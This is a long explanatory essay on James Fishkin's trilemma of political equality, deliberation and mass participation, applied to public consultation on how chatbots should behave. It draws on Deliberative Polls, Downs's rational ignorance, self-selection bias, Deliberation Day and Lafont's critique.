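# The trilemma of political equality, deliberation and mass participation

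## What does the trilemma claim?

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, set out the trilemma of democratic reform in *When the People Speak* (2009). He named three principles that a democracy should honour: political equality, deliberation and mass participation. He argued that institutions that achieve any two will routinely undermine the third. For instance, a country can count every vote equally and get most of its citizens to the polls, but most of those voters won't have studied the question on the ballot.

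Companies that consult the public face the same problem as anyone else who does. Suppose a developer wants the public's view on how its chatbot should behave, such as whether it should give an opinion on abortion when asked or agree to play a romantic partner. The developer can convene 500 randomly chosen people for a weekend, with briefings and experts, and ask them at the end. It can open a website and collect votes from a large crowd, perhaps tens of thousands. Or it can pay a polling firm to question a large random sample. The weekend produces the most carefully considered answers but involves the fewest people. The website attracts many people, but nobody can tell whom they represent. The survey represents the population, but respondents answer without preparation, giving whatever opinion they have that day.

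In an AI input exercise, a developer or government asks outsiders how AI should behave or how society should govern it. Developers run these exercises because engineering can't settle questions that depend on values, such as whether a chatbot should volunteer a political opinion. Without outside input, a few employees of one company decide such questions for users in many countries. Governments are writing rules for a technology on which many voters have not yet formed a view, so an ordinary opinion poll is of little use to them. Both also want legitimacy, since people who dislike a rule may accept it more readily if they believe the public had a say in it. That motive deserves some suspicion, because the developer usually picks the question and the method and can ignore the answer. Fishkin does see a place for companies, and the publisher's description of his latest book, *Can Deliberation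 Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, lists corporations among the possible users of deliberation.

### The three principles

Political equality means equal consideration of everyone's views. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) define this as equal voting power, meaning that everyone in the relevant population has the same chance of casting the deciding vote. They judge that chance without considering how anyone has voted before or leans now. One person, one vote meets this standard. Drawing voters by lot and counting their votes equally also meets it, because every member of the population starts with the same chance of casting the deciding vote.

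The definition depends on a "relevant population", which for a national law is roughly the citizens. For a chatbot, the population is harder to define. It could include only the users, but a chatbot's behaviour also affects people who never open it, such as the pupils of a teacher who plans lessons with it. A developer has to decide which of these people to count before it can claim to have treated everyone equally.

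Deliberation means forming a view by weighing competing arguments and good information in discussion with others. Fishkin and Luskin set five conditions for it. Participants support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, and they answer arguments with counter-arguments. They talk and listen with civility. They judge arguments on their merits, regardless of who makes them. Every view that a significant part of the population holds gets some attention. These conditions cover only procedure, so a group can meet them and still end up divided. They also come in degrees. A dinner-table argument may partly satisfy two or three, and a well-run meeting may satisfy all five more fully.

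In 2005, Fishkin and Luskin stipulated that deliberation must involve other people, for the practical reason that they knew of no other way to meet the five conditions to any significant degree. They left open the possibility that a person could deliberate alone, particularly if new technologies came to substitute for dialogue with others. An AI system that argues the other side with its user is an obvious candidate for such a technology.

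Fishkin uses "mass participation" to mean that most of the affected population actually takes part. Voting in a national election counts, even though most voters deliberate little, but a right that everyone has and hardly anyone uses, such as the right to challenge a law in court, does not. He values participation as a proxy for consent because he thinks people who will live under a decision should have done something to make it, beyond being represented by people who resemble them.

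Equality and participation are easy to confuse because a fair lottery gives everyone a chance to take part. If a country with 50 million adults chooses a panel of 500 by lottery, each adult has the same one-in-100,000 chance of a seat. This satisfies political equality perfectly, but 99,999 of every 100,000 adults do not take part. Seating everyone once would require 100,000 panels, which would take more than 1,900 years at one panel a week.

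In ancient Athens, an equal chance of serving came close to actual participation, because the city was small and rotated its offices often. This isn't possible in a modern state. Fishkin's *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019) describes a citizen body of between 30,000 and 60,000 men, which excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners. A Council of 500, chosen by lot, decided which proposals the mass Assembly could consider. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen calculated that about one citizen in three served on the Council at least once, and one in four was president of Athens for a day.

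### Minipublics and the Deliberative Poll

A minipublic is a small group, chosen by lot to mirror a population, that meets to deliberate. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on deliberative democracy, reason that if the group is representative and deliberates under good conditions, its conclusions should match what the whole population would think under similar conditions. This inference depends heavily on both conditions being met. The result is also hypothetical by design, since the population has not deliberated this way and may well hold a different view.

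The first condition depends on random sampling, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and an equal one in the simplest case. Accuracy depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a minipublic can, in principle, represent a very large country. For a question that splits people evenly, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size. With 500 people, that is about 4.4 percentage points, and it is almost the same whether they are drawn from 30,000 Athenians or 300 million Americans.

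Self-selection, where people decide for themselves whether to join, offers no such guarantee, however many take part. Fishkin (2000), in *Virtual Democratic Possibilities*, describes *Time* magazine's worldwide vote on the person of the century, which had separate categories for thinkers, statesmen, entertainers and captains of industry. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, led in all of them. Turks had organised a campaign by postcard, fax and internet that brought in millions of votes. More voters would not have corrected the error, because it came from who chose to vote.

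Fishkin's own minipublic is the Deliberative Poll, which he first proposed in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation methods. As Fishkin and Luskin describe it, the organisers interview a random sample of people about the issue, then invite them to take part. Those who accept receive briefing materials that set out the main arguments for and against each proposal, usually after an advisory board of interested parties has checked them for balance. The participants then gather in one place, typically for a weekend. They alternate between randomly assigned small groups and plenary sessions, where they put the groups' questions to panels of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another. Trained moderators draw out the shy, restrain the talkative and make sure all the major arguments are heard. At the end, everyone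 answers the opinion questions again, in confidence. Some polls add a control group, a separate random sample that doesn't deliberate, so that the organisers can distinguish the effect of the event from that of the week's news.

A Deliberative Poll surveys participants before and after they deliberate and compares the results, without requiring them to agree on anything. Citizens' juries usually work towards a joint statement or verdict. They are also smaller, with a couple of dozen members compared with two or three hundred in a Deliberative Poll, according to Fishkin and Mansbridge. In eight Texas polls on electricity supply, which began in 1996, Fishkin reports that the share of participants willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. In Mongolia, where a sample of nearly 700 considered changes to the constitution in 2017, support for a second chamber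 of parliament fell from 61 to 30 per cent. South Korea's government, which was generally against nuclear power, let a sample of nearly 500 decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors. The participants voted 59.5 to 40.5 per cent to resume construction, and the government complied. By then, Fishkin and his collaborators had used the method more than 100 times in 28 countries; The Creative Process, an interview series, gives a later figure of more than 150 times.

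Some self-selection remains, because organisers can invite a random sample but can't make everyone attend. Fishkin and Luskin compared those who attended with those who didn't and found the attenders older, better educated and more interested in the topic, "but not by much". They also found that participants learned a good deal. In a 1999 Australian poll on becoming a republic, the share who knew how the proposed rules would let a prime minister remove the president rose from 16 to 73 per cent. They had thinner evidence that confident, educated people did not dominate the small groups, since it rested on the impressions of the participants and researchers. All of this evidence comes from the people who designed the method, which is a reason for some caution about the impressions, but less about the survey figures.

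### Any two, but not all three

Fishkin claims that institutions that achieve two of the three goals routinely fail to achieve the third. A minipublic combines political equality with deliberation but leaves out nearly everyone. A referendum with high turnout combines political equality with mass participation, but voters have little reason to study the issue, because a single vote will almost never decide the result. Large-scale open meetings would combine deliberation with mass participation but undermine political equality, because keen people attend and their views count for more than those of people who stay away. The word "routinely" limits the claim to what familiar institutions can be expected to do. Fishkin has long argued for an unfamiliar one, Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which all voters would meet to discuss the issues before an election.

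Fishkin expects ordinary practice to achieve at most two of the three goals of political equality, deliberation and mass participation, and many consultations achieve fewer. He classified consultations by whose opinions they collect and whether those opinions are "refined" or "raw". An opinion is refined if its holder has tested it against opposing arguments and reasonably good information, and raw otherwise.

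| | People who choose themselves | A random sample | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw opinion | Call-in and website polls | Ordinary opinion polls | Referendums |
| Refined opinion | Discussion groups | Deliberative Polls | Deliberation Day |

The developer's three options fall in three different cells. The weekend for 500 is in effect a Deliberative Poll, so it secures two of the three principles. The survey is an ordinary opinion poll and secures only political equality. The website vote belongs in the top left-hand cell, which Fishkin considered neither representative nor deliberative. It doesn't achieve mass participation either, despite the large turnout, because 50,000 votes amount to only one in 2,000 of the chatbot's 100 million users.

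### How the formulation changed

Fishkin started with a different set of principles. *Deliberative Democracy* (2011), a reader's summary on a personal blog, describes a 1991 text in which he saw a tension between deliberation, political equality and non-tyranny, meaning the prevention of mob rule and similar dangers. That list does not include participation. His later papers cite his 1991 book, *Democracy and Deliberation*, for a simpler conflict between two of the values. Fishkin and Luskin cite it for the point that American reforms such as primaries, referendums and the direct election of senators gave the public more say but, as a side effect, reduced the deliberation behind political decisions.

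Fishkin added participation to the trilemma gradually. In the 2000 paper it appears as the "everyone" column, and Fishkin lists as a disadvantage of the Deliberative Poll that the rest of the population remains "largely untouched". In a paper for a Berlin conference in February 2008, he described a conflict between inclusion and the public's collective thoughtfulness, but added that the trade-off was not inevitable. The three-way version followed a year later in "The trilemma of democratic reform", a chapter of *When the People Speak*. He did not always use it after that, and in 2019 he again wrote of an "apparently forced choice between two fundamental values", political equality and deliberation.

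Replacing non-tyranny with participation shifted the trilemma's focus somewhat, from what a decision does to people to who makes it. Because the 2009 version has no principle against mistreating people, a public could satisfy all three of its principles, with everyone taking part, well informed and equally counted, and still vote for a chatbot rule that treats a small religious group badly.

Fishkin called the third principle "inclusion" in 2008, and some later authors do too, including Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, who built an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. The word is looser than "mass participation" because it can cover both having an equal chance to take part and actually taking part. Fishkin has granted that one could call a well-run lottery inclusive, since everyone has the same chance of selection. By that standard, the developer's weekend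 for 500 includes every user of the chatbot, though only the 500 who attend are included in the sense of mass participation.

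## Why would achieving two of the principles undermine the third?

Fishkin's claim is about familiar institutions, so the way to check it is to take the usual method for each pair of principles and see where it fails. For political equality and deliberation, the usual method is a random sample, whose 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of the population that holds an opinion and n is the number of people in the sample. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, at about 4.4 percentage points for 500 people and 3.1 for 1,000. If exactly half the country favours a rule, about 95 in every 100 samples of 500 will put support between 45.6 and 54.4 per cent.

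The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, which also helps to explain why these samples stay small. Going from 500 people to 1,000 roughly doubles the bill for travel, hotel rooms and moderators but narrows the margin by only 1.3 percentage points. Organisers who care mainly about accuracy therefore have little reason to invite more people, and nearly everyone is left out of the deliberation.

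The more people differ, the more a country loses when a few hundred speak for a few million, as O'Flynn and Sood argue in *What Would Dahl Say?*, an assessment of minipublics against the democratic standards of the political theorist Robert Dahl. If everybody were the same, one person could speak for all. A minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population is represented in proportion if a sample of 500 includes five of its members. But if the sample then breaks into 33 groups of about 15, at least 28 of the groups will discuss the issue without hearing from any of them.

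An organiser who wants both deliberation and participation can admit anyone who is interested, as public hearings and online discussion forums do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, cite online forums as the current example of this pairing and say that forums fall short on equality because of unequal access and organised interests. American regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency must hold public hearings before adopting a major regulation, and they can call the process inclusive because anyone may attend. O'Flynn and Sood object that the people who attend tend to be better educated, to feel strongly about the issue or to represent well-funded groups.

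A mass vote serves participation and political equality, because most people can join and every vote counts the same, but deliberation suffers because voters have little reason to study the question. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reduces the three pairings to a two-way choice, "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". Its example of superficial participation is the open comment period on a proposed regulation, in which people send in views without engaging with anyone else's and officials struggle to find anything useful among many near-identical comments. Most people never comment on a regulation, however, so this is a weak example of mass participation. The two-way choice also omits equality, so it doesn't address whether the many who take part resemble everyone else.

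These failures have three separate causes: weak incentives, skewed selection and lack of time. A remedy for one can leave the others unchanged.

### Rational ignorance

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, gave the standard explanation of why voters don't study. A rational person, he assumed, does something only when the return exceeds the cost. Political information costs time even when it costs no money. The return is whatever the voter gains from choosing the better option over the worse one, and a single voter's choice produces that gain only if it decides the result. For a self-interested voter, then, an hour's study is worth

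(chance that one vote decides) × (how much the hour improves the choice) × (benefit of the better result)

The first term, the chance that one vote decides the election, is tiny. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated it from state polls a week before the 2008 American presidential election. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

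Suppose that electing the better candidate is worth $10,000 to a voter, that an hour's study raises the voter's chance of picking that candidate by 20 percentage points, and that the voter values the hour at $20. The table shows the return on that hour and includes two invented cases, a website vote on a rule for a chatbot and a panel of 500 people with the power to choose the president. In those two cases, the chance that one vote decides the result is assumed to be roughly one divided by the number of voters.

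| Who is voting | Chance of deciding | Benefit of the better result | Return on a $20 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American voter, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | $10,000 | 0.003 cents |
| Voter in one of the four states | 1 in 10 million | $10,000 | 0.02 cents |
| One of 50,000 voters on a chatbot rule | 1 in 50,000 | $5 | 0.002 cents |
| Member of a panel of 500 choosing the president | 1 in 500 | $10,000 | $4 |

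Although the chatbot vote has far fewer voters than a national election, each voter has slightly less reason to study the question because much less is at stake for any one user. Voters will therefore probably answer quickly.

Downs thought most people would be better off if everyone studied politics, since a government facing well-informed voters would have to follow the policies that served the majority. But each person enjoys those policies whether or not they studied. Governments often deal with this kind of problem by compulsion, as when they tax everyone to pay for an army. Downs didn't think compulsion would work for knowledge, because knowledge is hard to measure, nobody agrees on how much a citizen needs, and the intrusion would probably do more harm than better voting would do good. He noted that democracies had gone no further than making schoolchildren take courses such as civics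 and history.

The calculation changes for a voter who cares about other people. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, discusses a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord about elections decided by a single count of votes, unlike the American presidential contest with its state-by-state system. If the forecast of the vote share has a single peak and the result isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one in the number of voters. The benefit to society grows with the number of people, which roughly offsets the smaller chance of deciding a larger election. Even at the 2008 average chance of 1 in 60 million, if the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the hour's study has an expected value of $100 to the country, five times its cost. Gelman accepts the reasoning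 for close, high-stakes elections but not for lopsided ones. In California, for example, about 15 to 20 million people vote for president, but the chance of a tie is far below 1 in 20 million.

Downs's conclusion therefore depends on voters being selfish as well as numerous, and many voters aren't selfish. The fact he set out to explain is better supported than his explanation. Fishkin cites a large body of research showing that the public in almost every country knows little about politics and pays it little attention.

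Mass votes can produce good decisions even when individual voters know little. In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, Martinelli (2003) splits rational ignorance into a weak claim, that individual voters learn almost nothing, and a strong claim, that the result is no more likely than a coin toss to serve the majority. In his model, uncommitted voters can buy a hint about which of two options is better for them, and more reliable hints cost more. As the electorate grows, each of them buys less information, which supports the weak claim, but the strong claim can still fail because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If a million voters each have a 50.1 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

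In Martinelli's model, how well a large electorate chooses depends largely on how much effort it takes to learn the first bit of information. If it takes almost none, as when a voter overhears the news, large electorates do better than a coin toss, and under some conditions they are almost certain to choose correctly. If even the first bit takes real effort, voters in a large enough electorate learn nothing and do no better than a coin toss. The model also assumes that voters' information is independent, whereas a misleading advertisement can push millions of people the same way at once. And a majority that chooses correctly because individual errors cancel out has still not deliberated in Fishkin's sense, since hardly anyone in it has weighed an opposing argument.

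A minipublic changes the incentive by making the group smaller. In *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011), Fishkin writes that members have one vote in a few hundred and one voice in about fifteen in their discussion group. He reports that more than two-thirds of the opinion questions in Deliberative Polls show a significant change by the end. Yet the vote is probably not the only reason people make the effort. In the table, a vote on a panel of 500 is worth only $4 against an hour valued at $20, even with the presidency at stake, and most minipublics merely advise. Organisers make up much of the difference by paying participants, covering their travel and seating them with a dozen or so others who will hear what they have to say.

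### Who volunteers

Downs thought a rational person might still study politics for pleasure, because the election looked very close, or in order to sway other voters or lobby the government. He expected the lobbyists to be mainly people whose income depended on the policy, because most people earn their money from one or two sources but spend it on hundreds of things. A steelmaker has good reason to learn the details of the steel tariff, while someone who buys a car every ten years does not. By the same reasoning, most people stay away from an open meeting, and those with the most to gain attend.

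A small difference in willingness to participate is enough to distort the result. Suppose a population of one million is evenly split on a question, and an organiser invites everybody to take part. If 2 per cent of one side accept (10,000 people) and 1 per cent of the other side accept (5,000 people), the participants split 67 to 33. Treating them as a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.8 points, but the actual error is about 17 points.

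Recruiting more people in the same way does not make the group fairer. If a publicity campaign doubles both sides' participation rates, 30,000 people take part and the split is still 67 to 33. The split would be the same if everyone on the keen side and half of the other side joined, even though that would be 750,000 people, three-quarters of the population. The bias shrinks only when the less keen side's rate starts to catch up. Pollsters often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, such as the young, but that works only for traits they can measure and whose true share they know. Here they would need to know the split of opinion, which is what they were trying to find out.

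Barack Obama's team ran into this problem after the 2008 election, when it invited the public to propose and rank ideas for a "Citizen's Briefing Book". According to Fishkin, the self-selected participants gave top priority to legalising marijuana and online gambling, even though the country was in an economic crisis and fighting two wars. He also mentions self-selected polls in which Alan Keyes and Ron Paul, presidential candidates with very little public support, appeared as leading contenders. Organised supporters can't dominate a random sample in this way, because they can't choose to join it.

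They can still accept invitations at a higher rate, which brings back some of the same problem. O'Flynn and Sood found that roughly three-quarters of the people invited to 14 Deliberative Polls did not attend. About 92 per cent of those invited came to a local poll in China, but only 12 per cent came to one in Greece and 4.1 per cent to one in Argentina. Those who came typically knew significantly more than those who didn't. In Greece, the share of women among participants was 23 per cent lower than in the sample originally recruited. If people on one side of an issue accept at 30 per cent and people on the other at 20, an evenly divided list of invitees becomes a 60 to 40 panel, and the margin-of-error formula doesn't account for that imbalance.

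The first survey in a Deliberative Poll lets the organisers check for such a skew, and Fishkin thinks the weekend samples tend to be highly representative in both attitudes and demographics. That may well be true of the better-run polls, but it is hard to believe of one that 96 per cent of the invitees skipped.

### Speaking time

Deliberation requires a sample of the public because a large population can't all talk to one another in a reasonable time. Twelve people who speak for three minutes each need 36 minutes. At the same rate, a million people need 50,000 hours, or about 24 years of 40-hour weeks. The Assembly of ancient Athens met in a space that held about 6,000 people, and giving each of them three minutes would have taken 300 hours.

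The time spent in discussion, added up over all participants, grows even faster than the length of the meeting, because everyone has to sit through everyone else's speech. The group of 12 uses 7.2 participant-hours, while the meeting of a million would use 50 billion.

Even a minipublic is too big for one conversation. Giving 500 people three minutes each would take 25 hours, more than a weekend allows, which is one reason Deliberative Polls divide their samples into small groups. Time is short in these groups too. O'Flynn and Sood estimate that in a group of 20 with five hours for several issues, each member gets ten minutes to speak. An equal division would give each 15 minutes if the moderator never spoke. But in two online Deliberative Polls, many participants hardly spoke at all, and the more knowledgeable ones spoke far more than the rest.

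A million people split into groups of 12 could finish in the same 36 minutes if all the groups met at once. But that would take more than 83,000 moderators, each participant would hear only 11 other people, and somebody would still have to combine 83,000 discussions into one result.

Consultations that try to hear everyone without splitting them into smaller groups can take years. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys, after complaints that the old system might discriminate against older people and overlook medical urgency. The consultations were open to everyone affected, and it took 20 years and many rounds of feedback to produce a new formula. Doctors' and patients' groups both praised the formula, which weighs ten variables.

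### Which of these causes could technology remove?

Time is the most promising constraint to relax. People who write their opinions down don't have to wait for a turn to speak, and software can read what they write. Tessler and colleagues point out that a human mediator can't combine a thousand opinions, whereas a language model can in principle process them all at once. Their experiments used groups of no more than five, so the claim about a thousand opinions is a projection. Software may also be able to moderate thousands of small groups at the same time.

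If each of a million people wrote 100 words, reading them all at 240 words a minute would take one person almost 7,000 hours. An AI mediator's summary shortens that, but participants still have to read the summary, write a reply and come back as the discussion moves on. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, gives this as the limit of AI mediators, which speed up mediation without reducing the effort for participants.

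The pandemic provided something close to a test of whether making participation easier makes participants more representative. When local planning meetings in Massachusetts moved online, residents could comment on new housing without leaving home. In *Still Muted*, Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) matched 798 people who spoke at these meetings between March and September 2020 to the voter file. The share of speakers who were white was 13 percentage points higher than among voters in general, the share over 50 was 22 points higher and the share who owned their homes was 25 points higher. The gaps at in-person meetings had been much the same. Support for the new housing was also similar, at 13 per cent of online speakers and 14 per cent of in-person speakers. Researchers at the University of Maryland analysed 955 testimonies on 194 environmental bills from the state's 2021 session, when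 every hearing was online, and also found that legislators were not hearing from a representative public.

Neither case is a controlled experiment. The pandemic put extra strain on renters and young families, the people the meetings lacked, and Einstein and colleagues warn that other subjects, such as policing, might attract different participants. Still, if travel and childcare had been the main obstacles, removing the journey should have made some difference to who spoke. Even when a zoning meeting is convenient, most people would rather do something else. Using AI could also deter some people, since *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion that used it.

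Technology can make study quicker, but it can't strengthen the incentive to study by making one vote among millions count for more. Suppose a chatbot could compress the hour's reading into one minute. For a voter who values time at $20 an hour, that minute is worth 33 cents, still about 10,000 times the average American voter's return in 2008. By Downs's reasoning, such a voter would skip the minute too. Martinelli's model gives more reason for hope, because a large electorate can do well when the first bit of information takes almost no effort to get. A short answer from a chatbot that people already have open comes close to that, but it would have to be accurate, because if millions of voters ask the same chatbot, its mistakes won't cancel out.

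## Is the trilemma a necessity or a fault of existing institutions?

Fishkin's trilemma is a claim about what to expect when a large society pursues two of his three principles with the practices it already has. He doesn't argue that political equality, deliberation and mass participation contradict one another, and a small group can satisfy all three. In a housing co-operative with twelve members, everyone can attend a meeting, hear the arguments about replacing the roof and cast one vote. Fishkin's claim is therefore looser than an impossibility theorem, which would rule out every conceivable institution. The economist Kenneth Arrow, for example, proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

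Fishkin allows that a whole nation may occasionally achieve political equality, deliberation and mass participation together. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that Americans engaged deeply with their constitution during the founding, Reconstruction after the Civil War, the New Deal and the civil rights movement. Fishkin thinks Ackerman may be right, but points out that nobody designed these episodes and that ordinary politics looks nothing like them.

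This makes the claim hard to refute. A single counterexample would disprove a theorem, but a defender of the trilemma can set aside any success as a historical accident or an unfamiliar institution. A more useful question is what an institution that satisfied all three principles would look like, and what obstacles it would face. Fishkin's own candidate is Deliberation Day.

### Deliberation Day

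In *Deliberation Day* (2004), Ackerman and Fishkin proposed a national holiday two weeks before each major American election. Registered voters would meet near their homes, in groups of fifteen and assemblies of 500, and each would receive $150. The holiday would last two days, so that half the electorate could attend each day while the other half kept the country running.

The New York Review of Books set out the timetable in its October 2004 review. Voters arrive at a local school or other public building and watch a televised debate between national politicians. Small groups, of about a dozen people in Fishkin's later descriptions, then spend an hour choosing questions. Each group's representative puts them to local party spokespeople in front of the whole assembly. After lunch everyone repeats these steps, and at five o'clock they sign out and collect their cheques.

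Ackerman and Fishkin's holiday would not increase each voter's tiny chance of deciding the election, so they address rational ignorance by paying voters for their time. For someone who values an hour at $20, $150 covers seven and a half hours, about the length of the programme. They blame public ignorance more on institutions than on citizens, and compare their idea to the secret ballot. In the nineteenth century, American party bosses could watch people vote and reward them for it. A curtain around the booth stopped this without making anyone more virtuous. Ackerman and Fishkin admit that public ignorance has no equally simple fix.

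People called the plan utopian mainly because of its cost. *From Debates to Deliberation*, an article by Ackerman and Fishkin for the Center for American Progress, put the operating expense at less than $2 billion for 50 million people at 90,000 sites, including lunch and school buses. That is less than $40 a person, so it can't include the stipends, which would add $7.5 billion. At the same rates, a day for all 105 million people who voted in 2000 would cost about $20 billion. Ackerman and Fishkin thought lost work would be the biggest cost of any new holiday, so they proposed replacing Presidents' Day instead of adding one. The plan is expensive for a country that already holds elections without it, but a government that wanted it could pay for it.

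Turnout is a more serious difficulty. Ackerman and Fishkin argued that the holiday would succeed even if only a third of voters came, because no politician could ignore the millions of votes that might shift. That is a good reason to expect better campaigns, but a third of voters is not the bulk of the population. Even the 50 million participants they budgeted for would be just under half the number who voted in 2000. Everyone's vote would still count equally on election day, but the discussions beforehand would overrepresent the people who chose to come. Fishkin concedes that such a crowd, unlike a random sample, can't show what the whole public would think. He adds that an exit poll could show this if nearly everybody came.

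Unlike a national sample, neighbourhood meetings also risk making participants' views more extreme, since neighbours often have similar politics. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 people in Colorado. Groups from liberal Boulder and groups from conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal, the conservatives were more conservative, and opinions within the groups varied less.

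Fishkin's own groups don't systematically polarise in this way. Sunstein (2000) acknowledged this and attributed it to their setting and to briefing materials that cover each issue. Deliberation Day falls somewhere between the two cases because it would put neighbourhood groups in front of speakers from both parties, and evidence from 63 people in two cities is too limited to show which it would resemble. Meeting online could mix people from different places. Fishkin now favours an online version run by an automated moderator, chiefly because it is cheaper.

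A reviewer in the New York Review complained that Ackerman and Fishkin wrote as though cost were the only objection anyone would raise, and asked whether politicians would corrupt Deliberation Day. Californian progressives had created ballot initiatives and recall votes to give ordinary people power over politicians and the wealthy, who later used both for their own ends. The reviewer was partly reassured by the thought that candidates who expect a whole day of questions have more reason to tell the truth.

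Even with enough money and good design, the public could deliberate on only a small share of the decisions a government makes. The plan would put two to four issues on the agenda, whereas Congress, by the review's count, considers about 2,500 bills a year. At four issues a day, the public would need 625 days of deliberation for each year of legislation. The trilemma therefore looks like a fault of existing institutions, which money and political will could fix, if the public takes up one large question at a time, but it is close to a necessity for everything a government decides, because people don't have the time. A developer with hundreds of chatbot rules to settle would face the same limit.

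### Must everyone else defer blindly?

While Deliberation Day remains a proposal, organisers who want both equality and deliberation will mostly turn to minipublics. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that giving a minipublic the power to decide would make a country less democratic.

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) describes a minipublic as both a mirror and a filter. Random selection makes it a mirror of the population, and deliberation filters out careless opinions. But the more deliberation changes the members' minds, the less they resemble the public. If the members deserve power because their judgement is better, then experts might deserve it more, and there is no reason to insist on a cross-section of the country. Their similarity to everyone else becomes a weaker reason to give them power once they have changed their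 views and everyone else hasn't.

A sample that resembles the population as a whole does not resemble each person in it. It reproduces the country's disagreements, so it will usually contain a majority and a minority. Lafont points out that a person who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. In the same way, nobody can sensibly trust the majority of a minipublic before knowing which side it took.

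Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, defines "blind deference" as deferring to someone without any reason to expect the decision one would have reached oneself with the relevant information. A voter who chooses representatives by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about tax policy and follows a party that shares her values does not. On this definition, a voter who defers to a panel only because she believes it will probably get the right answer also defers blindly, because the right answer may go against what she cares about.

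Lafont also objects to how Fishkin uses the trilemma. On her reading, he treats it as an excuse to settle for a second best, in which a few hundred people get equality and deliberation and the rest get no participation. She says she would accept a second best that brought a country closer to self-government, but argues that asking the many to follow the few takes it further away.

### The Japanese pension poll

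Fishkin replied with an example from 2011, when the Japanese government was considering a change to the pension system. Under the existing scheme, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, which gets harder as the population ages. The alternative was a "funded" system, roughly on Chile's model, in which workers would each invest for their own retirement. Among participants in a Deliberative Poll, support for the funded system fell from 69 per cent before deliberation to 29 per cent after it. Participants did not want to carry the investment risk themselves, and more of them came to favour a higher consumption tax if the money went to support the existing scheme. Fishkin says the government eventually followed the same logic, though this doesn't show that the poll persuaded it.

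He concludes that people outside the room don't have to follow blindly, because they can see the reason for the change and judge it. He also concludes that since a government has to follow some majority, it might as well follow one that has thought about the question. Similarly, if a jury voted before and after a trial, we would want the court to use the second vote.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® on the Pension System in Japan* records only 127 participants at Keio University in Tokyo on 28 and 29 May. The organisers had drawn 3,000 people, of whom 2,143 answered the first questionnaire (Keio University, 2012). With 127 people, the margin of error on the final figure is about 8 points, far too little to explain a fall of 40. The 96 per cent of those drawn who did not take part are a bigger worry, even if some of them would have come had there been more places.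 People who will give up a weekend to discuss pensions may respond to arguments differently from people who won't.

If the sample is sound, though, the result weakens Lafont's objection more than Fishkin noticed. For support to fall from 69 to 29 per cent, at least 58 per cent of the original supporters (40 of every 69) must have changed their minds. A supporter who didn't take part, and who knows of nothing that sets her apart from those who did, should conclude that she would probably have changed her mind too. This gives her a reason to expect to agree with them, so her deference isn't blind by Lafont's definition.

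Lafont comes close to granting this. The political philosopher Robert Goodin asked her about a citizen who accepts a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their way as often as possible. She agreed that this citizen would not be deferring blindly, but added that people care less about how often they lose than about what they lose. Average odds also don't reassure people who know they aren't average, such as members of a small religious group when the question is about religion, so the objection still stands for them.

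### Which of the other points survive?

Fishkin is right that he no longer simply settles for second best. *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* makes Deliberation Day his first choice and presents the trilemma as a problem to overcome, while Lafont relied mostly on his 2009 book. But in 2020 Fishkin acknowledged that nobody had yet achieved it. The "PBS Deliberation Day" of October 2004 was a set of minipublics, with randomly selected groups in 17 cities, and the second-best option is still the one used in practice.

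Fishkin also turned the charge of leaving people out back on Lafont. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* relies heavily on the right of every citizen to challenge a law in court. Fishkin objected that hardly anyone does so, perhaps no more people than sit on minipublics. Courts can also disappoint the people who rely on them. The US Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage, but it had earlier struck down key parts of the Voting Rights Act.

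Lafont answered that she had never meant to count litigants. A lawsuit matters because it forces a public argument about reasons, and even the losing side gets a reasoned judgment that it can challenge later. She notes that newspapers improve public debate even though their readers don't write them. This is a fair defence of courts, but it doesn't answer Fishkin's point, because Lafont has no plan for getting most people to deliberate. She asks instead that citizens keep control over decisions and can make up their own minds about them, which is different from requiring mass participation.

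The two disagree less about minipublics than they seem to. Lafont opposes giving minipublics power only where it bypasses the public. She would welcome a minipublic that vets citizens' proposals before they go to parliament, or one that gives a minority evidence that an informed sample came to share its view. Most Deliberative Polls only advise, so they meet her condition more easily than the South Korean one, which in effect decided whether to finish two nuclear reactors.

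### Cohen, Habermas and a qualified yes

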